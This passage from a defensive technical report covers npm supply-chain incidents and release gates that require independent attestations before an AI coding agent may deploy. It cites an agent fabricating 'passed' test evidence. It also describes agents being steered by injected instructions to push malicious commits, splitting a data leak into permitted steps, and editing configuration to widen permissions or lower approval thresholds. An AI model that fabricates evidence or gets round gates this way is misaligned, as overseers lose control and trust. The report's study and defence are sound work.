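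TanStack then removed the risky type of workflow, pinned its outside build components to exact versions, and required second factors that resist phishing. In June, GitHub changed its standard tool for fetching code so that commonly exploited workflows no longer load an outsider's version of the code unless the project explicitly allows it. By then, attackers had already used the stolen access to do harm elsewhere. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports that the attack reached it the same day. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

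### Red Hat: a branch that nobody had reviewed

The Red Hat packages of 1 June passed npm's check because npm accepted the output of a counterfeit workflow run from temporary branches. The intruder used those branches because changes to the main branch had to go through reviewed pull requests.

BoostSecurity recovered nine of these branches from one part of the campaign, each of which had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds. The account remained active for about nine and a half hours. According to BoostSecurity's reading of npm's documentation, npm checks the organisation, the repository, the workflow's filename and, if the maintainer has set one, the environment name, but not the branch or the workflow's content. The research group Datadog Security Labs suggests otherwise, listing the branch and commit among the details that can inform npm's decision. The Red Hat incident supports BoostSecurity's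 reading, since npm accepted packages from a branch that had existed for about a second.

The provenance was again accurate. For one malicious package, it lists the repository, the commit and the temporary branch, which has a random-looking name that no maintainer would choose for a release. A check that required builds to come from the release branch would have rejected the package based on its signed provenance. The usual check only confirms that a package has provenance from the expected repository, so it does not detect the wrong branch.

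Maintainers can close the gap with a GitHub environment, a named set of rules that a job must satisfy before it can run. npm checks that the identity token contains the environment's name, and GitHub allows only chosen branches to use the environment. The setting is optional. PyPI uses the same model for Python packages, so it has the same gap.

Publishing from arbitrary branches succeeded, so BoostSecurity infers that the Red Hat project required no environment, but it has not seen the project's settings. It also has not confirmed how the intruder got the maintainer's credentials, though its leading theory is malware on a developer's computer.

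The intruder also pushed commits to working branches, adding settings that start the malware when someone opens the project in an editor or begins a session with a coding agent. npm could delete the bad packages but could not clean those branches. An agent that opened one could run the attacker's code with whatever access the agent had, including any permission to push.

### keyv and GHAPPIER: stolen accounts with the right to push

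In the next two attacks, the malicious code was in the main branch, and the build service packaged it faithfully.

keyv is a small JavaScript library for storing data, and many other packages depend on it. On 4 August 2026, a commit to the project's main branch added malware and a script to run it during installation. The project's regular pipeline then published the result. Raj (2026), in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*, found valid npm signatures and valid provenance on this first wave. Its eleven packages had about 515 million downloads a week between them, although the sum overstates the number of separate users because some of the packages install others. Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account.

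The malware then spread to other maintainers' packages, mostly through stolen npm tokens and without provenance. By Raj's count the same day, it had reached 384 packages and 1,136 versions, and the list was still growing. A user who required provenance would have refused most of the packages in the later spread but accepted every one in the first wave, which had nearly all of the downloads. Requiring provenance also blocks the many legitimate packages that lack it. A less strict rule would refuse a new version without provenance only if earlier versions had it.

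The attack of 9 September was far smaller and targeted dforge-mcp, a server for the Model Context Protocol, through which AI agents connect to outside tools. As described earlier, the attacker changed the release workflow so that a push to the main branch would publish without supervision. Infosecurity Magazine adds that someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes, and that the first malicious version failed to install but the second worked. The second version contained GHAPPIER, a program that loads further malware. GHAPPIER started when a user launched the server rather than during installation, so npm 12's restrictions on install scripts would not have stopped it.

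CloudSEK investigated the attack and concluded that the attacker exploited no software flaw and only used a stolen key to do what its owner was allowed to do. npm's command for checking signatures would have passed the release. CloudSEK traced the same malware to at least 65 public repositories and 22 accounts, but could not determine how the attacker got the maintainer's access.

### Which expectation would have refused each release

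The table compares the checks that passed with a stricter one that would have failed.

| Release | What went wrong | What matched | What would have refused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 11 May | hostile code inside a genuine build | repository, workflow and main branch | an isolated level 3 builder, or comparison with an independent rebuild |
| Red Hat, 1 June | an unreviewed branch could publish | repository and workflow filename | a requirement for a protected release branch |
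| keyv, 4 August (first wave) | a stolen account could change the main branch | repository and regular pipeline | evidence that a second person had approved the commit |
| GHAPPIER, 9 September | a stolen account could change the main branch and the release workflow | repository and workflow identity | evidence of a second approval, including for changes to the workflow |

Stricter checks for one kind of failure do little to prevent the others. Rebuilding keyv from its source would have reproduced the malware, which was in the source. A level 3 builder would still have packaged the Red Hat branch. Requiring releases to be built from the main branch would have stopped the Red Hat packages but not the other three attacks.

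Some projects already have users verify more than the repository. The Janssen Project, which makes identity software, gives its users verification commands that specify both the expected repository and the release tag, a label that marks one commit as a particular version. A package built from a temporary branch fails that check. But in many repositories anyone who can push a commit can also create a tag, so tags need protection too.

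For keyv and GHAPPIER, a verifier needs evidence about the source. SLSA version 1.2 added a Source Track, whose attestations record whether branch protection was active, whether a change met the review requirements, and who took part. A verifier can require these alongside build provenance. Neither Raj nor Underhill reports whether anyone reviewed the malicious keyv commit, so it is unclear whether a review requirement would have blocked that release. If a project has only one maintainer, a verifier that requires review would reject all its releases, including legitimate ones. BoostSecurity also concedes that branch rules cannot stop an attacker who has stolen the only maintainer's credentials.

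npm's staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves each version with a second factor, suits small projects better. Evil Martians' *The secure way to release an npm package in 2026* recommends setting the trusted publisher so that it can only stage a version, and refusing tokens altogether. The pipeline can then propose a release but not complete it. BoostSecurity believes this would have stopped the automated publishing at Red Hat. It would probably have held the other three releases as well, unless the attacker could also supply the second factor or the maintainer approved without looking. Since GitHub introduced it in May as an option, a user cannot assume that any particular package has this protection.

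Another defence, which needs no cryptography, is to delay adopting new versions. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's dependencies, has ignored ordinary new versions until they are three days old. GHAPPIER's working version was the latest for less than an hour, well within that delay. The delay only helps if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, and Dependabot exempts security updates so that urgent fixes arrive at once.

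Few organisations could check the build, source and review records for every package they use. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary attestation, in which a trusted verifier checks the records and signs a single result. Users then have much less to verify, but the signer becomes another trust anchor, and the agent must not be able to influence the signer's verification policy.

### Push access as release authority

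An agent that can push to a repository has the authority to release if a push starts a publishing workflow that npm trusts. This is true even if the agent holds no npm credential and was instructed only to fix bugs.

In July 2026, attackers obtained the access token of a bot belonging to AsyncAPI, an open-source project for describing software interfaces. Microsoft (2026) reports that they used it to push unauthorised commits to branches that published automatically. The project's legitimate release workflows then published the resulting packages with valid provenance. A similar attack on a coding agent with the bot's access would not require a stolen token. A malicious instruction in a bug report might lead the agent to make the commit itself, and the provenance would look the same.

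The payment company therefore has to find out which pushes can lead to a release. Suppose it has protected the main branch and confined the agent to working branches. The agent can still publish from a working branch if it can edit workflow files and npm's rule covers only the repository and a workflow filename. An environment limited to the main branch prevents this as long as the agent cannot change the environment's rules. If merging to the main branch publishes a new version, anyone who can approve a merge can also release.

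Old permissions make the search harder. In October 2026, two GitHub accounts pushed a credential-stealing workflow that Socket found in tens of thousands of repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* reports that some of the repositories had been inactive for a decade. One belonged to Uber, and the owner of the account that pushed to it still had write access as the project's original author. Socket had seen no resulting malicious releases on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust registry. An agent that works through a developer's account inherits any forgotten permissions, while an agent with its own account can start with access to a single repository.

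SLSA's list of threats includes a bot that is allowed to submit changes without review, and the remedy is to have two people review every change, including those that bots write. A related problem applies directly to coding agents. Someone who controls a bot and also has a personal account can write a change with one and approve it with the other, so the history shows two participants when there was only one person. SLSA suggests barring bots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews when they do. The first option hardly suits a company that uses an agent to write code. Under the second, the engineer who asked the agent to fix the double charges could still review its pull request, but somebody else would have to approve it too.

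## Release gates that require independent attestations

If a push starts a publishing workflow, anyone who can push can release. A release gate removes that power by checking evidence before the agent's request reaches the live system. The payment company's deployment hub is such a gate. Salfeld-Nebgen published its design in June 2026 and modelled it on the rules for human professionals. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different authority, but nobody inspects the doctor's reasoning. The hub likewise lets the agent plan freely and only prevents it from carrying out certain listed actions by its own power.

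### One deployment through the hub

The company publishes a machine-readable contract for each governed action, listing the required statements, the services that issue them and the data format. The agent reads the contract at run time, so the company can add an attester without changing the agent. To deploy, the agent declares its intent and receives an identifier (int-7f3a), which is random so that nobody can collect statements for it in advance. The agent then collects signed statements from the test system, the code-review system and the scanner, and submits all three.

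The hub checks that no statement is missing and that each has a valid signature and identifier and has not expired. It then copies the facts into a single set and applies the policy. If the policy permits the deployment, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a signed token for that action only. It records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

Salfeld-Nebgen writes the policy in Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. The same facts always produce the same decision, so an auditor can reproduce the decision later. The policy has six conditions. The paper gives the test system's values for two of them, and the other four values here are the least favourable that the policy would accept.

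| Condition | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | test system | true |
| Coverage of at least 80 percent | test system | 94.2 percent |
| At least two approvals | code review | 2 |
| No unresolved comments | code review | 0 |
| No critical vulnerabilities | scanner | 0 |
| No high-severity vulnerabilities | scanner | 0 |

All six conditions hold, so the hub permits the deployment. Coverage is 14.2 points above the floor, but this surplus cannot make up for failing another condition. The hub would refuse a deployment with full coverage but only one approval. He and Yu (2026) prove in *Cognitive Admission Control* that a gate which adds up a score lacks this protection. If an unrelated feature can grow without limit, it will eventually outweigh a required condition that the action fails.

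Now suppose the agent makes three more requests, each with one faulty set of statements. The identifiers and arrival times are illustrative.

| Fault | What the hub finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed test statement | valid signature, but the identifier is int-7f3a and the current request is int-9b20 | refuse |
| Expired review statement | valid signature and identifier, but it expired at 12:05:00 and arrived at 12:06:30 | refuse |
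| Missing scan | two valid statements, and none from the scanner | refuse |

In the last case the hub refuses before it applies the policy, so it cannot treat a missing scan as evidence that there are no vulnerabilities. He and Yu's own gate classifies each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown. It denies release if a scan finds a critical flaw, but if the scan is missing, it requests that specific evidence, which the agent can then try to obtain.

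### What each source may establish

*Nidus* (2026) describes an agent that fabricated evidence by submitting records for features it had never tested. The records were marked "passed" and named a governance audit as the witness. The hub would reject such a record because the agent does not hold an attester's key.

A registered attester can also make claims outside its role. Suppose the test system sends a statement with a valid signature and a matching identifier, but includes an extra field asserting that the security scan was clean. When two services supply the same field, the hub adds the source's name to each, so the test system cannot overwrite the scanner's result. But if the scanner's statement omits that field, the hub could use the test system's value instead. The data formats in the action's contract could forbid the extra field, although Salfeld-Nebgen does not list such a check.

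Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, makes the check explicit. His framework, published in September 2026, covers software, firmware and circuit boards. Each source of evidence has a profile, which the agent cannot edit, listing the properties that the source can establish. For a passing item of evidence *e*, the gate trusts only

TrustedProps(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*)).

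Here properties(*e*) is the set of properties the item claims, source(*e*) is the service it came from, and Cap is that service's profile. The symbol ∩ gives the elements that are in both sets. If the test system claims "tests passed", "coverage measured" and "scan clean", but its profile contains only the first two, the gate accepts only those two. Koch's strict version would reject the whole item.

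The rule prevents evidence for one kind of claim from being accepted as proof of another, an error that a signature check would miss. In Koch's examples, a unit test cannot establish human authority, and a list of software components cannot establish that the software meets its requirements. The rule also keeps build provenance from counting as permission to release.

Koch then defines when the evidence for a claim is sufficient. Let Req(*c*) be the set of properties that claim *c* requires. The evidence is sufficient when

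Req(*c*) ⊆ ⋃ TrustedProps(*e*),

where the union covers every passing item that supports *c*, and no supporting item reports a failure or an error. In other words, the trusted properties together must include everything required, and nothing may contradict them.

For the payment service, "ready to deploy" might require passing tests, measured coverage, two approvals and a clean scan. The test system attests to the tests and coverage, the review system to the approvals, and the scanner to the scan. Without the scanner's attestation, the set of attestations is incomplete. If a second scanner reports a critical flaw, the set is complete, but the contradiction between the scanners blocks the release. A gate that accepted any clean scan would ignore the second scanner's report.

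This protection covers only the evidence that reaches the gate. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent carries the statements, so it could discard a failed test result, rerun an unreliable test, and submit only the pass. The company could prevent this by having the test system send every result directly to the hub, or by allowing only one test run per identifier.

### From "present" to "effect-authorised"

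Evidence may be sufficient but apply to the wrong build or an outdated policy. Koch therefore orders the gate's conclusions in stages, and reaching one stage never implies reaching the next.

| Stage | What the gate has established | Example that fails at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Present | a record exists | no scan report |
| Structurally complete | the record has every required part | a scan report without a result |
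| Sufficient | trusted properties cover the claim, without contradiction | test results offered as proof of approval |
| Admissible | the evidence matches this exact build and policy, is current, and is independent enough | a test of Monday's build |
| Eligible | every claim, authority, risk and exception is in order | approval by someone without the authority to give it |
| Effect-authorised | a last check just before execution still passes | approval withdrawn a minute earlier |

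The policy and acceptance criteria stay fixed once verification begins. If the payment build reaches only 78 percent coverage, the team may propose a lower minimum for future releases but cannot lower it for this one. An authorised person may waive a requirement within a stated scope and period. The gate then records the result as "waived" rather than "pass", so later readers can see that the check did not pass.

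Many simple checks stop at the first or second stage. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how often this causes errors. Solozobov generated 64 synthetic records of agent decisions in eight formats, leaving eight records complete and removing evidence or introducing a conflict in the other 56. Each checking rule had to decide whether a record could establish details such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy.

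| Rule for accepting a record | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly accepted, as a share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An activity trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record with a valid format exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four types of document all exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes a validator for its own format | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The ledger rule is the closest to a simple signature check, since it accepts signed entries, chained records and delegation tokens. It wrongly accepted every record with a missing policy, missing delegation or conflicting identities. The two strict rules made no errors on this set, although a document checklist could still pass a real record that lacks a necessary fact.

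Solozobov's own scorer also accepted none of the insufficient records. It judged individual properties correctly 56.25 percent of the time, but only 25 percent of the time when the property was what action the agent had requested or performed. It can therefore refuse a record correctly without identifying what the record lacks. The error rates reflect how he built the cases and do not estimate how often real records are deficient. He deliberately chose weak rules as a lower bound.

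### What independence is worth

Salfeld-Nebgen argues that separate attesters distribute trust, because no single party supplies the whole basis for a decision. A simple illustration shows when this helps. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of compromising each of three attesters, the chances are independent, and each attester vouches for a different fact. The chance that the attacker can falsify at least one fact is

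1 − (0.99)³ ≈ 0.0297,

or about 3 percent. Each extra attester for a new fact raises this figure.

A bad build's chance of getting through depends on which checks it would fail. If it would fail only the tests, the attacker has to compromise only the test system, and the chance is 1 percent. If it would fail the tests, the review and the scan, the attacker has to compromise all three attesters, and the chance is one in a million. Separate attesters therefore protect strongly against a build that several of them would reject, but add nothing when only one could detect the fault.

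Now suppose all three attesters check the same fact and the gate requires two to agree. The chance of compromising at least two is

3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 percent, roughly a thirtieth of the risk with one attester. The company would need nine attesters to protect three facts this way. If one administrator controls all three attesters for a fact, an attacker with a 1 percent chance of taking over that administrator's account has at least a 1 percent chance of falsifying the fact, and the benefit disappears.

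Koch's ban on contradictory evidence is stricter than a two-of-three vote. If all three attesters must report and any failure blocks the release, an attacker must again compromise all three. But one faulty attester can block a good release. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting a failure, the gate blocks about 3 percent of good releases.

He and Yu find weaknesses that attesters share by listing the possible root causes of error. They then find the smallest number of causes that could corrupt enough attesters to approve a false claim, which they call the structural cut. Suppose attesters A and B depend on the same cloud account, C depends on another, and any two can approve. The cut is one, because a fault in the first account corrupts both A and B.

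Adding an independent attester D does not help as long as any two votes suffice, since A and B can still approve together. Requiring both C and D raises the cut to two accounts. If each account has an independent 1 percent chance of compromise, the chance of a false approval falls from at least 1 percent to 0.01 percent. A common dependency missing from the list of causes can invalidate this calculation.

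Separate AI reviewers pose this problem acutely. Koch defines five classes of independence:

- I0: the same agent checks its own work in the same context.
- I1: the check uses a fresh context.
- I2: a separate verifier role has protected requirements and test inputs.
- I3: an authenticated party performs the check and cannot change the work, the policy or the criteria.
- I4: a qualified person, team or organisation performs the check and is organisationally independent.

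Each critical claim has its own minimum class. A second call to an AI model does not reach I3 or I4 just because it uses another prompt or another model. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes the independence of systems that separate the worker from the checker as "structural, not statistical". Different write permissions do not make errors uncorrelated. If the payment company's agent writes both the fix and the tests, the test system may still miss the refund error that the agent overlooked, even if it runs on a separate server with its own key.

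### What experiments have measured

Neither Salfeld-Nebgen's hub nor Koch's framework has been evaluated in production. The hub is a proof of concept. Koch's published code has tests showing that it applies his rules consistently in encoded scenarios, but he notes that these tests do not demonstrate fewer defects in production. Most of the measurements come from related gates.

He and Yu tested their gate on simulated requests to promote a standby database to primary, which can lose data if the standby has fallen behind. They ran seven versions of the gate through 13 scenarios with 30 variations each, for 2,730 trials. A separate observer recorded what happened to the simulated database, independently of the gate's own reports. Each row covers 390 trials.

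| Gate | Completed without harm | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | 180 | 180 |
| Permission check and fresh checks of the database | 120 | 30 |
| Full gate | 120 | 0 |
| Full gate without live checks before dispatch | 120 | 30 |
| Full gate without limits on evidence type | 120 | 30 |
| Full gate without the structural cut | 120 | 30 |
| Full gate without requests for missing evidence | 90 | 0 |

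The permission-only total of 180 overstates useful work because it includes some promotions carried out after the agent had lost its authority. The fresh checks in the second row are a more informative comparison. They completed as many actions as the full gate and prevented most of the harm, failing only when three approving sources shared a fault.

The experiment also supports Koch's rule about sources. In one scenario, a static checker issued an authentic receipt falsely stating that the standby was up to date. The full gate rejected the receipt because static checkers cannot measure replication. Without limits on evidence type, the gate accepted it, which led to harm in all 30 variations.

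He and Yu tested the gate on 13 scenarios built around its own mechanisms, so the results cannot give a failure rate for real deployments. They also told the gate which sources shared a fault, which a company would have to discover itself. The tests did not use a language model. The full gate refused all 30 requests for which evidence was unavailable, even though the action would have been safe.

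The complete local check took little computing time. On a laptop-class chip, the median was about 5 milliseconds with one signed receipt and about 26 milliseconds with eight, excluding the time needed to collect the receipts.

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a gate for coding agents that treats "tested", "reviewed" and "done" as claims and lets work advance only with current evidence about the exact source code. The gate rejected all 18 kinds of tampering that the researchers tried on its signed receipts. The researchers also introduced faults and counted how often a coding loop amplified a problem that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 cases (1.7 percent) with a simple loop and 2 of 1,800 (0.1 percent) with the gate.

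Much of that gain came from making review binding. A loop with nearly the same computing budget, but whose reviewer could not block progress, had 14 such cases. The study tested one model family on 24 tasks, so results may differ for other agents and codebases.

A strict gate can also stop useful work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, gave coding agents 30 minutes to fix each of a set of real software faults. Their gate required every result and review to match the exact task, code and current state, and rejected anything ambiguous. An independent test judged the resulting code:

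| Arrangement | Correct fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Agent with an independent reviewer | 11 of 19 | 58% |
| Full evidence gate | 7 of 19 | 37% |

None of the 19 runs under the full gate completed the final step of its protocol. A company that released only finalised work would have withheld everything, including the seven correct fixes. Zhao and colleagues ended the study early, after seeing interim results, and the difference between the reviewed and gated agents could be due to chance (p = 0.125). They suggest moving the routine protocol work from the language model into ordinary software. This would also work for the hub, since fetching three statements and forwarding them requires no judgement.

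*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a little production experience with a similar gate at MewDesign, a commercial design product. Five pull requests reached the gate, which required approval of one exact commit before a test release. Three went on to the test environment and two stopped. In one case a new commit invalidated the earlier approval, and the workflow blocked reuse of the old test results. People kept control of production releases. The study shows that a team can operate such a gate, but it had no comparison group and leaves open whether the gate reduces failures.

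### What a correctly working gate still admits

Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that a gate can apply its rules perfectly to false information. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) tested this limit for signed-off claims by tool-using agents. Its checks rejected structural tampering in all 144 trials but accepted adversarially worded claims in all 16. The researchers expected this, because the checks test a receipt's integrity separately from whether the evidence supports the claim. Koch likewise excludes collusion among all the trusted providers and fraud by a person with genuine authority.

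A statement can also be true without showing that a release succeeded. At MewDesign, a deployment service once responded "request accepted" before the running software had changed. The response was correct, but it did not show that the new version was live, and signing it would not have helped. The team now also checks the identity and health of the running software.

The release policy may be wrong, and Salfeld-Nebgen's model cannot detect this. A badly chosen rule can block good builds as well as admit bad ones. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) audited five hand-written rules for tool-using agents by comparing each blocked action with the correct sequence of actions. One rule made no false blocks and accounted for most of the improvement in task success. Another had poor precision, and the paper recommends considering a revision before wider use. A company can audit its release policy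 the same way, by examining refused builds as well as faulty ones that got through.

The hardest limit to overcome is that a harmful goal can be split into permitted steps. Suppose an attacker manipulates the payment company's agent into leaking customer details. Over a month, the agent makes three requests: to add detailed logging for investigating double charges, to copy the logs to a shared analytics store, and to give a contractor's account access to that store. Each change passes its tests, has two approvals and produces a clean scan. The hub gives each request a new identifier and evaluates it separately, so it permits all three.

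In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the hub issues a signed receipt after each action, and the policy for a later action can require that receipt. In his medical example, a prescription for a transferred patient requires proof that the patient's earlier records were released through the same system. This ensures that a necessary step took place, but it does not detect when several permitted steps together cause a leak.

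The company could write a rule against granting outside access to any store that receives payment logs, but someone would have to foresee that combination, and the hub would need an attester with a record of where the logs go. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends human review for unusual patterns that no rule covers. The reviewer would need to see the earlier requests, because the last one on its own is a routine change of access.

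## What an approval must cover

Even a routine request can do more than its reviewers approved. Approval systems usually tie each decision to a single object, such as a workflow file, a script or a command, but the run that follows also reads other files. If somebody changes one of those files after the approval, the approved object stays the same, so every check on it still passes.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, gives an example using Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files describing them. Reviewers approve a workflow file, deploy.yml, and the gate records its path and SHA-256 digest. The workflow runs the command "terraform apply". The permissions that the deployment will grant are in another file, terraform/modules/iam/main.tf, which Terraform loads when the command runs. The approval then fails as follows:

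1. After the approval, somebody adds lines to the second file that let the deployed service write to a storage bucket.
2. The gate hashes deploy.yml, finds the recorded digest and accepts.
3. Terraform reads the edited file and grants the new permission.

The attacker needed only an ordinary contributor's write access to the second file, and did not forge a signature or change the approved file. If the payment company's agent is allowed to edit Terraform files, it could widen the payment service's permissions under an approval that two engineers gave before the edit. A signed digest of the build would not prevent this, because the Terraform files are not part of the build.

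Hossen made such edits on local copies of two public repositories. In one, the edit gave a role write access to a bucket that it could previously only read. In the other, the approved file was a program that decides how many people must approve a change. Its thresholds are in a separate settings file, and changing one line there lowered the required human approvals for high-risk changes from 1 to 0. A check on the approved file accepted both edits. An agent that can edit a release policy's settings can therefore change what the policy requires, even if it cannot edit the policy itself.

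### The authority set

Hossen calls the file presented for approval the "entrypoint" and uses "authority set" for all the files that the run is configured to read. For a repository in state R and a task t with its parameters, the authority set A(R, t) contains the entrypoint and every file reachable from it through references within the repository, such as a script it calls, a Terraform module or the settings that a policy reads. A particular run may not read every file in the set.

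Now let S be the set of files whose contents an approval fixes. The approval is sound if

A(R, t) ⊆ S,

which means that S includes the whole authority set. It is exact if S = A(R, t). Soundness provides the security, because a run that passes the check reads only repository contents that the approval covered. Exactness keeps the cost down. Any unnecessary file in S can invalidate the approval by changing, even though the change has no effect on the run.

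Some tools, such as Terraform, load every file in a directory, so an attacker could add a new file without changing the existing ones. An approval for such a tool must also cover the names and digests of everything in the directory, so that an added file causes a mismatch.

The authority set includes only files in the repository. It excludes packages the run downloads, third-party build components, the machine image, secrets and the current state of the cloud. These need their own controls, such as build provenance or exact version numbers.

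### Four ways to bind an approval

Hossen compares four ways of binding an approval to what will run. The last column of the table counts the commits after which a long-lasting approval would need renewal, out of 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories.

| What the approval fixes | What it can miss | Commits that force a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| One file | changes to every other file in the authority set | 246 |
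| The authority set | nothing in the repository, if the set is complete | 542 |
| A manifest, which lists files and their digests | any file that the manifest omits | 542, if it lists exactly the authority set |
| A whole commit | nothing in the repository | all 5,251 |

For the authority set, the checker computes one digest over all the files. It sorts their paths and, for each file, writes down the path, a zero byte and the SHA-256 digest of the contents. It then joins these records with line breaks and hashes the result. In symbols,

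d = H(r₁ ‖ newline ‖ r₂ ‖ … ‖ rₙ), with rᵢ = pathᵢ ‖ 0 ‖ H(contentsᵢ),

where H is SHA-256 and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Sorting fixes the order, as it does for the fields of a signed statement, and including the paths means that renaming a file changes the digest.

Hossen used a small gate to test what an approval must cover. An approved deploy.yml ran a script that read its permissions from policy.json. Editing policy.json did not change the digest of deploy.yml, so a gate that checked only deploy.yml still ran the script, which now reported "admin" among the permissions it deployed. The edit did change the combined digest of all three files, so a gate that checked the whole set did not run anything.

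A manifest is a separate file that holds the list, like a dependency lockfile. The approval records the manifest's digest, and the checker verifies the manifest first and then each file it lists. An attacker who changes a listed file and updates the manifest to match still fails, because the manifest no longer has the approved digest.

Approving a whole commit is the simplest arrangement, and Hossen recommends it wherever a run can use exactly one commit. At the payment company, for example, engineers approve a commit and the deployment job checks out that commit, so later edits don't affect the run.

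Standing approvals should not be tied to a whole commit, because they are meant to survive changes to the repository. For example, a developer may let an agent run a certain deployment command for weeks without asking again. If that permission applied to a single commit, fixing a typo in the documentation would end it. Standing approvals in Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, have the opposite problem. They match the text of a command and are not tied to the contents of any file, so no edit to the repository ends them.

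### How often the approved file stays the same

To build the set of 20 repositories, Hossen searched GitHub for files that pass part of their work to other files and found 141 candidates. Hossen assembled file sets for 30 of them and checked every reference by hand. The check removed 10 candidates, including seven whose authority sets Hossen could not complete, and changed the file list for 12 of the remaining 20. The final sets contain between 2 and 44 files, with a median of 5.

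Hossen examined up to 500 non-merge commits from each repository. Of the 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6 percent) left the approved file unchanged. All of them were ordinary development work, with no attacker involved.

| What the other files control | Commits that change the authority set | Approved file untouched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
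| Cloud and cluster permissions | 102 | 56 | 55% |
| What a deployment installs, and how | 184 | 145 | 79% |
| Package contents | 81 | 46 | 57% |
| Policy decisions | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Generated workflows | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Reusable workflow steps | 131 | 41 | 31% |
| Total | 542 | 296 | 54.6% |

The low share for generated workflows makes sense because the approved file is usually a generator, and editing it changes its output in the same commit. Deployment workflows are at the other extreme because they rarely change, while the settings and infrastructure files they depend on change constantly.

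One repository that deploys with Terraform supplied 130 of the 296 commits. Without it, the share falls to 166 of 381, or 43.6 percent. Three repositories account for 203 of the commits, and five had none. Resampling the 20 repositories gives a 95 percent interval of 35.6 to 70.6 percent, which is wide because the commits come from so few projects.

Hossen chose repositories in which the approved file depends on others, so 54.6 percent is not an estimate for GitHub as a whole. The count also includes any change to a file's bytes, even a new comment, and does not measure how often files change between approval and run. The count does show that a check on one file regularly misses changes in such projects.

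Fixing the whole authority set closes the gap, but a standing approval would then need renewal on 542 of the 5,251 commits, about one in ten. The rate varies widely by task, from 20 of 1,034 commits for policy decisions to 131 of 277 for reusable workflow steps. A team that had to renew an approval on nearly half of its commits might do better to approve each run separately.

### Whether the agent can name the files

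Someone has to supply the list of files, and the agent is an obvious candidate because it has read the repository and often writes the description that the user approves. Hossen tested two agents in this role in June 2026. Codex CLI 0.142.4 used gpt-5.5 with reasoning set to "none", and Claude Code 2.1.196 used claude-sonnet-4-6 with the standard settings.

Hossen used only four tasks. A Terraform deployment, a deployment with Helm (a tool that installs software on a server cluster) and a policy decision each depended on several files. The fourth task, a control, needed just one. In the main test, Hossen explained how to compute the combined digest and left the agent to decide which files belonged in it. Each agent did each task eight times from identical starting files. Hossen excluded two runs in which Codex read an earlier reference list outside its workspace, which left 62 records.

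| Task | Files in the audited set | Records covering all of them | Records covering exactly those | Different sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform deployment | 43 | 13 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 5 |
| Helm deployment | 43 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 1 |
| Policy decision | 2 | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 3 |
| Single-file control | 1 | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 3 |
| Total | | 59 of 62 | 24 of 62 | |

The agents computed 61 of the 62 digests correctly. Most of the inexact records included too many files, which is the safer error. For Helm, both agents always included the whole deployment directory, which is reasonable because Helm loads it. Counting those records as exact raises the number of exact records from 24 to 40.

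The three failures came from Claude Code on the Terraform task. Two of its eight records covered five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, although Claude Code noted in the accompanying summaries that the workflow uses Terraform. Both records had a valid format and a correct digest over the wrong files, so a gate that relied on either record would have accepted any change to the Terraform configuration. In the third failure, the agent wrote the paths in a different form, which was harmless because a gate that recomputed the digest would have rejected the record.

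Codex chose the right 43 files in all eight Terraform runs, while Claude Code produced four different sets from the same files and prompt. A company that tested Claude Code once on this task could have seen any of the four. The study covered only two agents, with eight runs per task, so it cannot give a general error rate, and other models or settings may do better. But a gate cannot verify from a single record that the record is correct.

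Hossen also let the agents raise a warning when one file was not enough. They raised it in 44 of 48 runs on the three larger tasks, but also in 15 of 16 control runs, so a gate cannot use the warning to identify which approvals need a longer list.

### Where a gate can get the list

Hossen recommends that the gate compute the digest itself and take the file list from a source it can check. Computing the digest at the gate removes formatting errors and prevents the agent from submitting an invented value. It doesn't catch an incomplete list, because a digest can be correct for the five files listed while 42 others are left out. Publishing the list with the digest would let the gate repeat the calculation but not detect the missing files.

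For some tasks, the deployment tool can supply the answer. Terraform can compare the configuration with the existing infrastructure, work out the necessary changes and save them as a plan before making any of them. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* explains that the saved plan contains a full copy of the configuration, the state of the infrastructure and the variables passed to it. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, applying a saved plan makes only the changes it lists, and a program can read the plan's configuration and module references as structured data. The payment company could use this as follows:

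1. A build job that the agent does not control creates the plan and saves it.
2. The engineers review the planned changes, and their approval names the digest of the saved file.
3. The gate computes the digest again and applies that file only if the two match.

An edit to the permissions file after the first step would have no effect, because the plan already contains a copy of the configuration. The gate has to make the comparison before it starts Terraform, since Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for confirmation.

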